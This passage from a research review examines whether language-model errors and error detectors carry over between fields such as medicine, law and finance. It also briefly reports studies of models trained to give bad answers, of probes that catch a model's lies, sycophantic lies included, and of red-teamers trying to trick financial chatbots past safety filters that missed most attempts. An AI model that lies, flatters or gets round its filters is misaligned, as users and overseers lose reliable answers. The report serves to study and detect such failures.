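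When the behaviour spreads, the kind of task seems to matter more than the field. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three fields (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they trained a model on bad answers and tested it on all 12. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, was more likely to misbehave when tutoring about finance than when critiquing something medical. This may be partly because some requests leave little room for misbehaviour. For instance, it is hard to write a harmful summary of a mathematical passage that still makes sense.

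These experiments all used models that researchers deliberately trained on bad answers, and most of the tests measured malice or danger. When an ordinary hospital model leaves out a follow-up appointment, the error isn't malicious. The experiments make a shared cause plausible for harmful advice, but they provide very little evidence about omissions or misread sources.

### Looking for a shared signal

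For ordinary errors, researchers have looked for a common signal inside the model, usually with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong. To train one, researchers record the model's internal activity as it answers many questions, then label each answer right or wrong. If wrong answers in medicine and law share the same signal, a probe trained on medical answers should also work on legal ones.

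In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors trained on one dataset generalised poorly to others.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) got a similar result with five small models and six domains. They measured the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The average was 0.783 in the domain a probe was trained on and 0.563 in the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single mechanism and that each domain involves different neurons.

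That conclusion is probably too strong, because the domains also had different tasks:

| Domain | What the model had to do | Probe's score in its own domain |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 |
| Law | Identify what a court had held | 0.796 |
| Finance | Judge the tone of a sentence | 0.811 |
| Science | Answer school science questions | 0.802 |
| Morality | Make everyday moral judgments | 0.846 |
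| Code | Spot security flaws | 0.585 |

Misjudging the tone of a financial sentence is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense, so a probe trained on trivia could fail to detect it even if invented facts have the same signature in every field. In addition, a third of the cross-domain tests involved code, where even the probe trained on code did little better than guessing. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained probes on the same data with different random starting points, the probes selected sets of neurons with an average overlap of only 0.467. Probes for two domains could therefore select different neurons even if the failures have the same cause.

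Probes can transfer perfectly between subjects when the task stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to tell a small model's lies from its honest answers about geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject made no mistakes on the other two. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The paper leaves testing on different kinds of lying for later work. The result also may not apply to accidental errors, since these differ from lies.

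*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies. So the model had a general signal for falsehood, but probes trained on a single type could miss it. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that two failures have different causes.

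A detector can also fail in a new field just because errors are more or less common there. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Detectors tuned on the fields with many hallucinations had an F1 score of only 0.06 on common-sense questions, about the same as if they had flagged every answer (0.05). Different error rates can't explain Vaddi and Vaddi's result, because their measure doesn't depend on how common errors are.

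### Knowing a rule and applying it

The first argument for local causes is that each field requires its own knowledge. In the earlier example, the model wrongly gave a 30-day appeal deadline to a user who had lost a case against a federal agency. It may never have learned that a 60-day deadline exists, or it may have learned both deadlines but failed to identify the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency. Both problems would produce the same answer, but showing the model the 60-day rule would reliably fix only the first.

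Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, tried to separate these two causes. They gave three Korean models 7,340 multiple-choice questions from Korean tests, including professional licensing exams, and collected 5,808 wrong answers. GPT-5.4 then read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and chose its main cause:

- In a knowledge failure, the model remembers a fact wrongly, attaches it to the wrong thing or never considers the rule it needs.
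- In an application failure, the model brings up the right knowledge but misapplies it, for example by misjudging whether an exception covers the case.

On questions that needed only a remembered fact, 69.8% of the wrong answers were knowledge failures and 21.1% were application failures. On questions that also required the model to apply a fact or rule to a case, each cause accounted for roughly 40%. Most of the rest were unusable answers or faulty questions.

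This comparison isn't quite fair, because the harder questions also tended to need more specialised knowledge. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote 287 new questions that needed the same knowledge as existing ones but made it harder to apply. Among the three Korean models, the share of wrong answers due to misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. Some rise was to be expected, since the researchers designed the new questions to be tricky in this way and discarded any that a weaker model could answer. It is more telling that the models kept making these mistakes even when given the necessary knowledge.

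The sorting depends on GPT-5.4's reading of the models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The study compares types of question rather than fields, but fields probably differ in how much they require applying rules to cases. Most of the questions on which two or more rules compete (72.8%) came from the licensing exams. Accuracy on questions with competing rules was 60.0%, compared with 88.5% where the link between rule and case was explicit. A field with many exceptions may therefore have more application failures, even if the model can recall the field's rules correctly.

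### Conflicting sources and unstated norms

Competing rules are similar to conflicting sources, which Meng and colleagues blamed for many failures in reading threat reports. Sources disagree in every field, so this cause isn't specific to one field. However, the way to settle a conflict, such as whether the newer source takes precedence, depends on the field.

A model can also fail because nobody told it what the field requires. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that an error does more harm in some situations than in others. Making up the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than making up how many people a lift can carry. Prompts usually don't state how much harm an error would do, so the model has to infer how cautious to be.

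Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer, because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points, so it should say "I don't know". The model could behave the same way in both settings and fail in only one.

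The same goes for additions to a document. If the prompt is only "summarise this report" and the hospital didn't want explanations, the failure comes partly from the missing instruction.

A single failure can have some causes that are shared across fields and others that are specific to one. Models may tend to guess in every field, for example, but the facts they have to guess and the harm caused by wrong guesses differ between fields. It may be more useful to ask which part of the cause is shared than whether a whole category has one cause.

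### Failures shared between models

Evidence that different models fail in the same way doesn't show that failures in different fields have the same cause. Every model might fail on the same legal questions, for instance because the relevant judgments are rare in all the models' training text, but we still wouldn't know whether they fail on medical questions for the same reason.

Saban's *FailureScope* groups tasks by which models fail them. Saban tested whether those groups could predict the failures of a model left out of the grouping. The best method predicted that the new model would fail on the same groups of tasks as the known model it most resembled. It scored 0.88 on the same scale as the probes, compared with 0.74 for predicting what most models did. Predictions were less reliable for older open models with many missing results. A similar method was close to perfect for six models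 with complete results, but no better than guessing for one older model, Yi-34B.

In conversation tasks, the models shared some failures but not others. All five models that Saban tested failed on a group of 162 tasks, most of them late in long conversations. On another group of 21 tasks, GPT-5.4 failed almost every time and the other four models never did.

The type of task also affects how much models have in common. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, collected bad outputs from five fairly small models and had a larger one write short programs, called filters, to recognise each model's typical mistakes. One filter, for example, looked for a software command that doesn't exist but that one model kept using. They then tried each model's filters on the other models' mistakes:

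| Task | Mistakes caught in the same model | Mistakes caught in other models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing MLIR, a specialised programming language | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Designing molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summarising conversations without private details | 83.4% | 68.1% |
| Writing TypeScript, a common programming language | 68.6% | 65.3% |

The filters for summaries transferred well because the models mostly made the same mistake, revealing people's names. In MLIR and molecule design, more of the recurring errors were specific to individual models.

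The TypeScript figure is misleadingly high. One filter rejected any output that began with blank space, because the model whose output it was learned from almost never wrote anything useful after that. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, often put blank lines before good code, so the filter rejected most of its output, good and bad alike. Since 95% of Gemma's TypeScript programs compiled, there were hardly any mistakes to learn filters from. The same problem is likely to arise with today's stronger models.

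## Do detectors and remedies built for one field work in another?

A hospital might want to know whether a law firm's error checker would work on the hospital's documents. The best evidence on such questions comes from experiments in which researchers build a tool with material from one field and test it in another. Most of these experiments involve exam questions or programming, but a few involve finance, medicine or law.

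### Using the wrong failure list

Cemri and colleagues tested whether AdaMAST's failure lists help outside the domains they were made for. In one test, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompts and code to raise its score on science exam questions. A model guided the rewriting by using a failure list to diagnose the agent's failures.

The final agent scored 37.8% with the matching list, 35.6% with a list from advanced mathematics, and 33.3% with one from competitive programming. The question set has only 40 problems, so the other two lists trailed the matching one by about one problem and two problems. In the paper's main experiment, the matching list led to 42.5% on the same set, so two tests of the same list differed by slightly more than the best and worst lists did here. An agent improved with free-form criticism and no list reached 35.0% in the main experiment, so the lists from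 other fields may have been no better than no list.

A comparison on 655 olympiad problems depends less on any single question. The agent developed with its own list of failure categories solved 91.9%, the one developed with the general MAST list 89.5%, and the one developed with free-form criticism 87.9%. A general list seems to give some of the benefit of a specific one. However, each search ran only once, so luck could explain some of the differences.

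In another test, a system had to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows how often it chose a successful attempt by two different agents:

| Source of the failure list | Terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Command-line tasks (matching) | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Competitive programming | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| Olympiad problems | 74.2% | 72.4% |
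| Science questions | 71.9% | 72.4% |

The wrong lists did about as well as the matching one, but we can learn little about the categories from this. The system also used 20 simple features of each trace, such as its length and number of errors, and a learned selector kept whichever features and questions best predicted success. Cemri and colleagues explain that the selector could ignore unhelpful parts of a list and rely on the general features. When they cut the matching list from 44 categories to five, accuracy for Terminus-2 stayed at 73.0%.

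The selector was also trained on other tasks in the same collection, so even the simple features were tuned to command-line work. A team in a new field would need to train its own selector on successful and failed attempts from that field.

### Warnings about other models' mistakes

*CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy that uses failure categories more directly. Small models answered training questions, and GPT-4o mini labelled the mistakes in their wrong answers and wrote a short critique of each. A larger model then received up to five of these critiques before answering a new question. The critiques covered the kinds of mistake that smaller models from the same family made most often.

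They tried this on mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions, and swapped the critiques between the two. For comparison, the "no critiques" column shows scores when the model saw five correctly solved examples instead:

| Questions | No critiques | Critiques from the other subject | Mixture | Critiques from the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
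| Science | 68.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Critiques from the other subject gave about two thirds of the gain that same-subject critiques gave (2.1 of 3.4 points in mathematics and 4.0 of 5.8 in science). Wu and colleagues suggest that both subjects share mistakes such as wrong assumptions, missed constraints and skipped steps. Same-subject critiques help more with misused formulas and confused scientific concepts.

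Part of the gain may come from seeing critiques of any kind. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the mathematics critiques no longer matched the expected mistakes, the average on the same two mathematics tests was 57.3. Science critiques about the right kind of mistake did slightly better (58.4), as we'd expect if failure categories transfer. But the margin of error on one of the two tests was almost five points either way, so a one-point difference could easily be chance.

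Changing the model family mattered about as much as changing the subject. A Qwen model gained a little over half as much from Llama models' mathematics critiques as from Qwen critiques, and the same was true of a Llama model given Qwen critiques instead of Llama ones. The larger models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, are several generations old. Exam questions in mathematics and science also have much more in common than a discharge summary and a legal brief.

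### General safety filters in finance

The largest test of general detectors in a professional field comes from Bloomberg. A safety filter is a program that reads what a user types or what a model writes, and flags anything that breaks a rule. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four general filters on financial question-answering systems. They first drew up 14 categories of risk, which fall roughly into four groups:

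- Familiar risks: discrimination, offensive language, defamation, personal information, attempts to trick the system into ignoring its rules, and "social media headline risk", which covers topics such as violence, weapons and self-harm.
- Financial risks: disclosing confidential information, recommending trades or brokers, and misconduct such as market manipulation.
- Unsuitable content: irrelevant material, advice on non-financial matters, and answers based on a false premise.
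- Risks to define for each case: those specific to a jurisdiction or a product.

In four exercises, people with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance tried to get unsafe outputs from the systems. Annotators labelled 5,898 of 10,400 inputs and 772 of 7,340 outputs as unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no filter should flag. Gehrmann and colleagues ran each filter with its original instructions, then with instructions that included the new categories.

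| Filter | Unsafe inputs missed: original | Unsafe inputs missed: new | Ordinary queries flagged: original | Ordinary queries flagged: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 93% | 98% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 77% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 83% | 78% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 65% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

With their original instructions, the filters also missed 88% to 99% of the unsafe outputs. Describing the new categories helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged about a third of ordinary queries. Even a much lower false-alarm rate can make a filter useless. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly flags 1% of queries when only one in 10,000 is malicious, and so blocks about 100 harmless queries for every malicious one.

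Many of the misses occur because rules differ between fields. "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock market fund, is harmless in general chat, but a financial firm may not want its system to answer it. A general filter that lets the question through is working as intended. Conversely, a general filter might flag an investor's legitimate question about whether a company has employed child labour.

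The largest group of unsafe inputs was 1,687 attempts to trick the system. Meta offers a separate tool for detecting these, which the study didn't test, so a full set of Meta's tools might have a lower overall miss rate than Llama Guard 3 alone.

The filters also did badly on headline risk, which they were supposed to cover. Llama Guard 3's F1 score was 0.94 on its developers' own test but 0.34 here, and ShieldGemma's fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Gehrmann and colleagues think that differing definitions explain only a small part of this. The definitions may explain more, since one input that some filters missed was a question about where to buy a gun for self-defence, which is more of a risk to a bank's reputation than to anybody's safety. The filters usually caught inputs close to their original categories, such as those about violent crime.

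All four filters date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may follow added instructions better. Someone would still have to write the financial rules.

### Hallucination detectors in law

Hallucination detection is simpler, since most detectors only compare an answer with a source. *GSAR* (2026) describes two common designs. HHEM is a classifier that labels an answer as hallucinated or not, given the source. RAGAS splits the answer into statements and has a language model judge how many the source supports. Neither design contains rules about medicine or law.

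*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM and a similar detector, LettuceDetect, on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for Indian consumer law. Both caught at least 97% of the hallucinations, but about 70% of what they flagged was not a hallucination. They wrongly flagged polite remarks, follow-up questions and common-sense statements such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines", because the retrieved documents didn't contain them.

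The researchers' own detector retrieves twice as many documents, summarises the earlier conversation and drops suspected errors it rates as minor. Its best version caught 94% of the hallucinations, and 54% of its flags were correct. The comparison may favour the new detector somewhat, because annotators worked from its output when looking for hallucinations.

These false alarms arose because the older detectors were designed for single factual answers but were applied to conversations. That has little to do with law, so the detectors would probably flag the same remarks in a chat about a broken washing machine or a sore knee. None of the changes that reduced the false alarms is specific to law either.

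Large general models can check legal claims quite well without special training. Demir and Canbaz had seven models compare short claims with full court judgments, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. That figure may be slightly high because the researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to build the test. Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misclassified by all seven models, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

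The models did worst on claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the judgment hadn't cited. On average they classified 72% of these correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash got 95% and Llama 3.3 only 24%, so the choice of general model matters a lot. The test gave each model the right judgment to read, whereas a real checker may have to find it. It also didn't cover whether the judgment applied to anyone's case.

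### Hallucination detectors in medicine

One general detector failed in medicine. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier on 21,000 general examples and tested it on biomedical claims, each paired with evidence from a research abstract. Its F1 score fell from 0.915 to 0.517, the same score a program would get by flagging every claim.

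Changing the cut-off for flagging a claim wouldn't have helped this detector much, because it was barely better than guessing at ranking claims by how likely they were to be wrong. It scored 0.515 on the scale used for probes. A new cut-off can help when errors are rarer in the new field, which was a large part of the problem in *HalluScan*.

Chundru and Biswas then trained three detectors on 484 biomedical examples:

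| Earlier training | Score on biomedical claims |
|---|---|
| General text | 0.582 |
| General text, then general hallucinations | 0.610 |
| Biomedical research papers | 0.808 |

Training on biomedical papers helped far more than training on general hallucinations. The test set had only 106 claims, so the difference between 0.582 and 0.610 means little, but the biomedical model's advantage is probably real. The two kinds of data also differed in more than subject, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers in the general data on request, and the detector may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

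Detectors can also fail to transfer within medicine. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), one detector that uses a medical model's internal signals scored 0.954 on automatically generated questions about research abstracts, 0.737 on hand-labelled questions of the same kind, and no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. By contrast, a classifier in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) scored 0.95 on text about clinical trials and 0.96 on artificial paragraphs about various disorders. How closely the new text and task resemble the old ones may predict transfer better than whether both belong to medicine.

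Some errors look serious only to someone who knows the field. In an example from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a chatbot told an anxious user that it had worked with many similar people "as a mental health professional". A general judge model gave this a low score for hallucination, but a detector that used features based on mental health knowledge flagged it with certainty. In a general chat, the sentence might be only an odd way of sounding friendly, but here a user could mistake the chatbot for a qualified therapist.

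*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends targeting specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination rather than looking for one detector that finds every kind. For example, a program that checks whether court cases exist needs little more than a complete database of cases, and the same program could look up journal articles for a hospital.

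### Retrieval and calculators

Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents before it answers, helps wherever the model would otherwise have to guess a fact. In tests with one model, *MuninAI* (2026), an agent system for research groups, reduced the share of answers with no supported claim from 38% to 3%. But the share with every claim supported rose only from 6% to 20%. The 20% is probably an underestimate, because the judge gave no credit for claims supported only by two passages together.

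A model also has to use what it retrieves. *Listen to the Context* (2025) tested two versions of a model for climate questions, the original and one that the researchers had trained to stick to its sources. LettuceDetect found no hallucinations in 6% of the original version's answers, with or without retrieval. For the second version, retrieval raised that share from 2% to 34%. If LettuceDetect raised as many false alarms here as in the legal chats, the true shares are higher, but the difference between the two versions is still large.

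Retrieval also left many errors in Anaokar and colleagues' legal chatbot. They built five versions, all with retrieval, and their detector found hallucinations in 47% to 63% of simulated chats. Telling the model to keep to the retrieved text made no clear difference. The best version, which divided the work among language models acting as a receptionist, a paralegal, a lawyer and a drafter, had about half as many hallucinations per turn as the basic one. These rates are probably too high, since nearly half of the detector's flags were wrong in the earlier test, but the ranking of the versions may still be right.

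Even perfect retrieval can leave errors that depend on a field's rules. In the earlier example of the appeal against a federal agency, a search that matches documents to the question's wording could easily return the 30-day rule, and the model would still have to identify the 60-day rule as the one that applies.

Running code has the same limitation. It fixes arithmetic in any field, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, but it doesn't ensure that the right numbers go in. If a court gave its judgment on 1 March, code will correctly add 30 days and get 31 March, even if the real deadline is 30 April. It will also correctly multiply a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram that is safe only for people with healthy kidneys. These errors may be harder to catch than invented facts because the source is real and the arithmetic is right.

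Meng and colleagues' experiment with threat reports fits this explanation, since better retrieval helped much more with conflicting sources than with unfamiliar threats.

### Training a model for the field

Training a model on a field's own texts, a seemingly obvious remedy for these local errors, often seems to make hallucination worse in medical imaging. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that general models gave hallucination-free answers a median of 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for medical models, though the two groups didn't differ significantly in general performance. The paper suggests that training on a narrow set of clinical texts biases models towards certain findings and makes them worse at detecting their own uncertainty.

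*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared two pairs of models, each with a general and a medical model of equal size. In both pairs, the general model did better on every type of image. But the models in one pair came from different companies, so medical training wasn't the only difference between them. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found more made-up or wrong numbers after training a model on financial text. According to the paper, common strict measures miss many of these errors because the numbers look plausible.

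Training for a field can still be useful for other purposes, as the biomedical detector shows. A detector has to interpret a claim and compare it with the evidence, while a model that writes answers can also use its new knowledge to make more convincing guesses.

A remedy's apparent success also depends on the detector used to measure it. Chundru and Biswas trained a small model to prefer faithful answers, and its hallucination rate, as measured by their general detector, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. They point out that the training and the detector relied on the same data. The detector also performed close to chance on biomedical claims, so a hospital couldn't have used it to check whether the remedy worked on medical text.

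### Which parts carry over

Comparing each claim with its source carries over well to new fields, at least with a strong general model. The evidence for this is fairly good in law, although it comes mostly from artificial claims about one court's judgments. Small trained classifiers carry over much less reliably. They have failed or raised many false alarms in finance, medicine and law, but the tests usually changed the kind of text along with the field, so we can't tell how much of the problem was caused by the change of field.

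Definitions of what to flag carry over only between fields with the same rules. The financial study is strong evidence that describing new rules to an old filter isn't enough. Warnings about general reasoning mistakes probably carry over in part, but the evidence comes from exam questions and the differences are small.

Retrieval and calculators should be useful in nearly any field that relies on documents or numbers, but how much they help may vary a lot. None of these studies applied the same remedy to the same kind of failure in two professional fields and had experts in both check the results. A hospital can therefore reasonably copy a law firm's retrieval system, but it can't assume its errors will fall by as much.

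## Do general test scores predict reliability in a particular field?

A hospital choosing between two models can usually find their scores on general tests, but not their error rates on its own records. The scores help only if the model with the better scores also makes fewer mistakes at the hospital. Even then, the hospital has to decide which mistakes matter most.

### A knowledge test in six domains

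*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models in several fields in the same way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write its 6,000 difficult factual questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

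Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The models can't search or consult documents, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Two of the measures are:

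index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and 5 partially right, and declines to answer 25. Its index is 10. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%, because it gave a wrong answer to half of the 60 questions it didn't get fully right. The rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

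The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. A model that got 98 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a rate of 100%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%) in a 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but it is a tiny model that presumably knew few of the answers and rarely guessed.

The index has a similar weakness, because a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at the launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 got slightly more questions right (39% against 36%), but with a hallucination rate of 81%, it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions, so its index was about −10.

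### Different leaders in different domains

At launch, models from three laboratories led in different domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was best in business, and xAI's Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues concluded that people should choose a model by its results in their own domain.

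That advice is sensible, but some of these differences could be due to chance. The top three models had overall scores between 0 and 5. If a domain has about 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a model's score is about five points either way. Comparing models is somewhat more precise because they all answered the same questions, but a narrow lead in one domain is still weak evidence that a model is better there.

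Newer models have since overtaken all three. The top score on the original questions rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Artificial Analysis presents the new domain results as a colour chart, scaled separately for each domain. A law firm can use it to compare models within law, but can't compare a model's colour in law with its colour in health.

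Different models also lead in different domains on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly all three times it is asked. Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall with 103 questions, two more than GPT-6 Astra, but it led in only three of the eight domains. However, each domain has only about 20 questions, so one question can move a score by about five percentage points. We should therefore expect the leader to vary by domain even if no model is really a specialist.

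Rankings probably do still differ between fields, but these leaderboards are weak evidence of how much.

### Why scores rise together

There is much stronger evidence that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. If the same models ranked near the top in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, a single number for each model would predict most of its scores. Researchers call this number a general factor and measure its strength by how much of the variation in scores it explains.

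In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. An earlier study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), reported a figure of 66%, compared with 40% to 50% for human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one factor accounted for about half the variation in a set of benchmarks that also included agent and vision tasks.

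Epoch AI, a research group, also compared how different tests rank models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, and Epoch AI gives 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that, of two randomly chosen models, the one that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

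A hospital choosing among current leading models should expect general test scores to be a weaker guide than they are across models of all ages. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so including both raises the correlation. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. Current leading models are much closer together, so their order is harder to predict.

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tried to address this by analysing each period separately. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. This might mean that models have become more specialised, but the later group had only four models. With so few, one factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

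Epoch AI's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the correlations provide little direct evidence about medicine or law. Some tests are also largely unrelated to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between a set of visual puzzles and the average of 11 standard benchmarks, although they tested at most ten models.

### What the general factor might be

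Whether a general score should predict performance in a new field depends on why scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything, so improvement should carry over to fields its developer never worked on. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on them at the same time. A hospital could then learn little from a high general score about how well a model performs any medical task that developers have neglected.

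Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent view in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Several Claude models were unusually good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If a single ability determined all the scores, that focus should have raised the mathematics scores too.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The paper's statistical model, which separates size from more specific abilities, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that didn't separate them.

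Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. A general score may therefore be better at predicting how many questions in a field a model can answer correctly than whether it will decline to answer the rest. According to a developer's blog post, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were only four points apart on Artificial Analysis's general index in June 2026, but their hallucination rates were 28% and 86%.

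Artificial Analysis' general index is now less useful for checking whether general ability predicts hallucination. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 as one of the index's nine tests, so the index and AA-Omniscience scores would be related even if general ability had nothing to do with hallucination.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that general ability carries over. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier comparison, tested seven general and four medical models and found that the general models hallucinated less. Doctors attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, and better general reasoning should help with that.

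But this comparison included some very unequal models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's flagship, scored over 97% when prompted to reason step by step, while versions of the much smaller MedGemma scored between 29% and 62%. A general test can probably separate models that far apart in any field, but it may not help in choosing between two flagships. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low general score and still be very capable in its own field.

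### Whether the test measures what the user needs

A score is valid for a purpose if it measures what the person using it needs to know. A score can be precise and repeatable without being valid. For example, a spelling test may give a job applicant the same mark every time, but it won't show whether the applicant can drive a lorry.

AA-Omniscience measures how well a model recalls facts from memory, which most professional tools don't have to do. An example question in its grading instructions is which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case. A law firm's tool could look that up in the judgment. A model could recall thousands of such details and still give a client a 30-day deadline for an appeal when the correct deadline is 60 days.

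Remembered facts can still help a model that searches. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that introduced the test, gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and find nothing useful. So the score is probably somewhat relevant to the law firm, but less than its name suggests.

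The test also cannot detect most omissions, because each answer is a single fact. Declining to answer carries no penalty, which suits a reference tool. But in IatroBench's case of the patient running out of alprazolam, declining to give a schedule was the failure the benchmark was designed to measure.

Ordinary accuracy also does not show whether a model is dependable, since the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time.

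### Good answers that didn't help people

The best evidence that a model's good score on medical tests may not carry over to ordinary use comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios. They then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

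Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search.

When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than people without the models. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without the models.

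Part of the loss happened because the models didn't get all the facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations. Participants then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants finally named.

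The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The three models came in a different order on each of these measures:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Chose the right action alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
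|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Each model came first once. The margins of error in the last column are about six points either way, so the order there could be due to chance. Still, doing best alone did not guarantee doing best with people.

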